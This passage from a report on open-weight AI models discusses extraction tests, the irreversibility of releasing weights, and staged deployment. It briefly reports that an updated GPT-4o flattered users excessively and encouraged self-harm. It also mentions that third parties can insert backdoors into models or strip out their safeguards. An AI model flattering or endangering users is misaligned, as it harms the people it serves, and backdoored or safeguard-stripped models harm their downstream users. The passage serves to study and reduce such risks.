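Google's report on VaultGemma is unusual in giving both an extraction result and a privacy guarantee. Reports on models without such a guarantee would be more useful if they gave separate results for different kinds of source, the highest extraction probabilities as well as the average, and the same measurements on unseen text. Someone deciding whether to use the model could then look up the results for the kind of data they were worried about.

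### Irreversible release and independent testing

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arguments for and against publishing weights. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to an earlier version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Nobody can reliably stop people from using or sharing existing copies, or monitor what they do with them.

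People can also modify the weights, by adding harmful abilities or removing safeguards, and pass the result on. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many hands, which gives more people a chance to insert a backdoor and makes it harder to tell who is responsible. They consider it difficult to remove knowledge from a trained model, and recommend more research on filtering the training data instead. One filtering method they describe used less than 1% of the training computation, but it also discarded many harmless documents. That work concerns dangerous knowledge, but a developer who wants to keep personal records out of a public model has the same reason to remove them before training.

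Independent researchers can study open-weight models in ways that hosted services don't allow. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the most capable ones of its time. SecurityNet could not exist without public models. Cooper and colleagues needed token probabilities to show how much of particular books Llama had memorized, and the Microsoft backdoor scanner requires access to the weights. If every developer offered only text through an API, outsiders would rely much more on developers' own reports.

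Findings from testing a public model often come too late to protect the people in its training data, because they can't undo the release. They can still help developers train later models more safely, and help users and authors decide what to do about the current one.

Developers can get some of the benefits of outside testing before they publish a model. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment, in which a developer first offers partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and adjusts its safeguards or plans before publishing the weights. An API trial alone would not reveal attacks that require the weights, so the developer could also let a few outside researchers test the weights under contract. But the developer chooses these testers and may control what they publish, and nobody else can check their results.

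Some tests need more than the published weights. Hubble and OLMo 2 were particularly useful because their developers also released the training data, so researchers could tell memorized text from lucky guesses. Casper and colleagues argue that open-weight safety research needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

The case for publishing weights is therefore strongest for a model trained on data that are already public, because outsiders can check the results and a leak reveals less new information. The case is much weaker for the hospital classifier, whose training data have to stay private. Outsiders couldn't check most of the privacy tests even with the weights, and the patients would bear the risk of a leak. The hospitals could keep that classifier behind a label-only API and publish the weights of a second one, trained only on public scans, for other researchers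 to attack.
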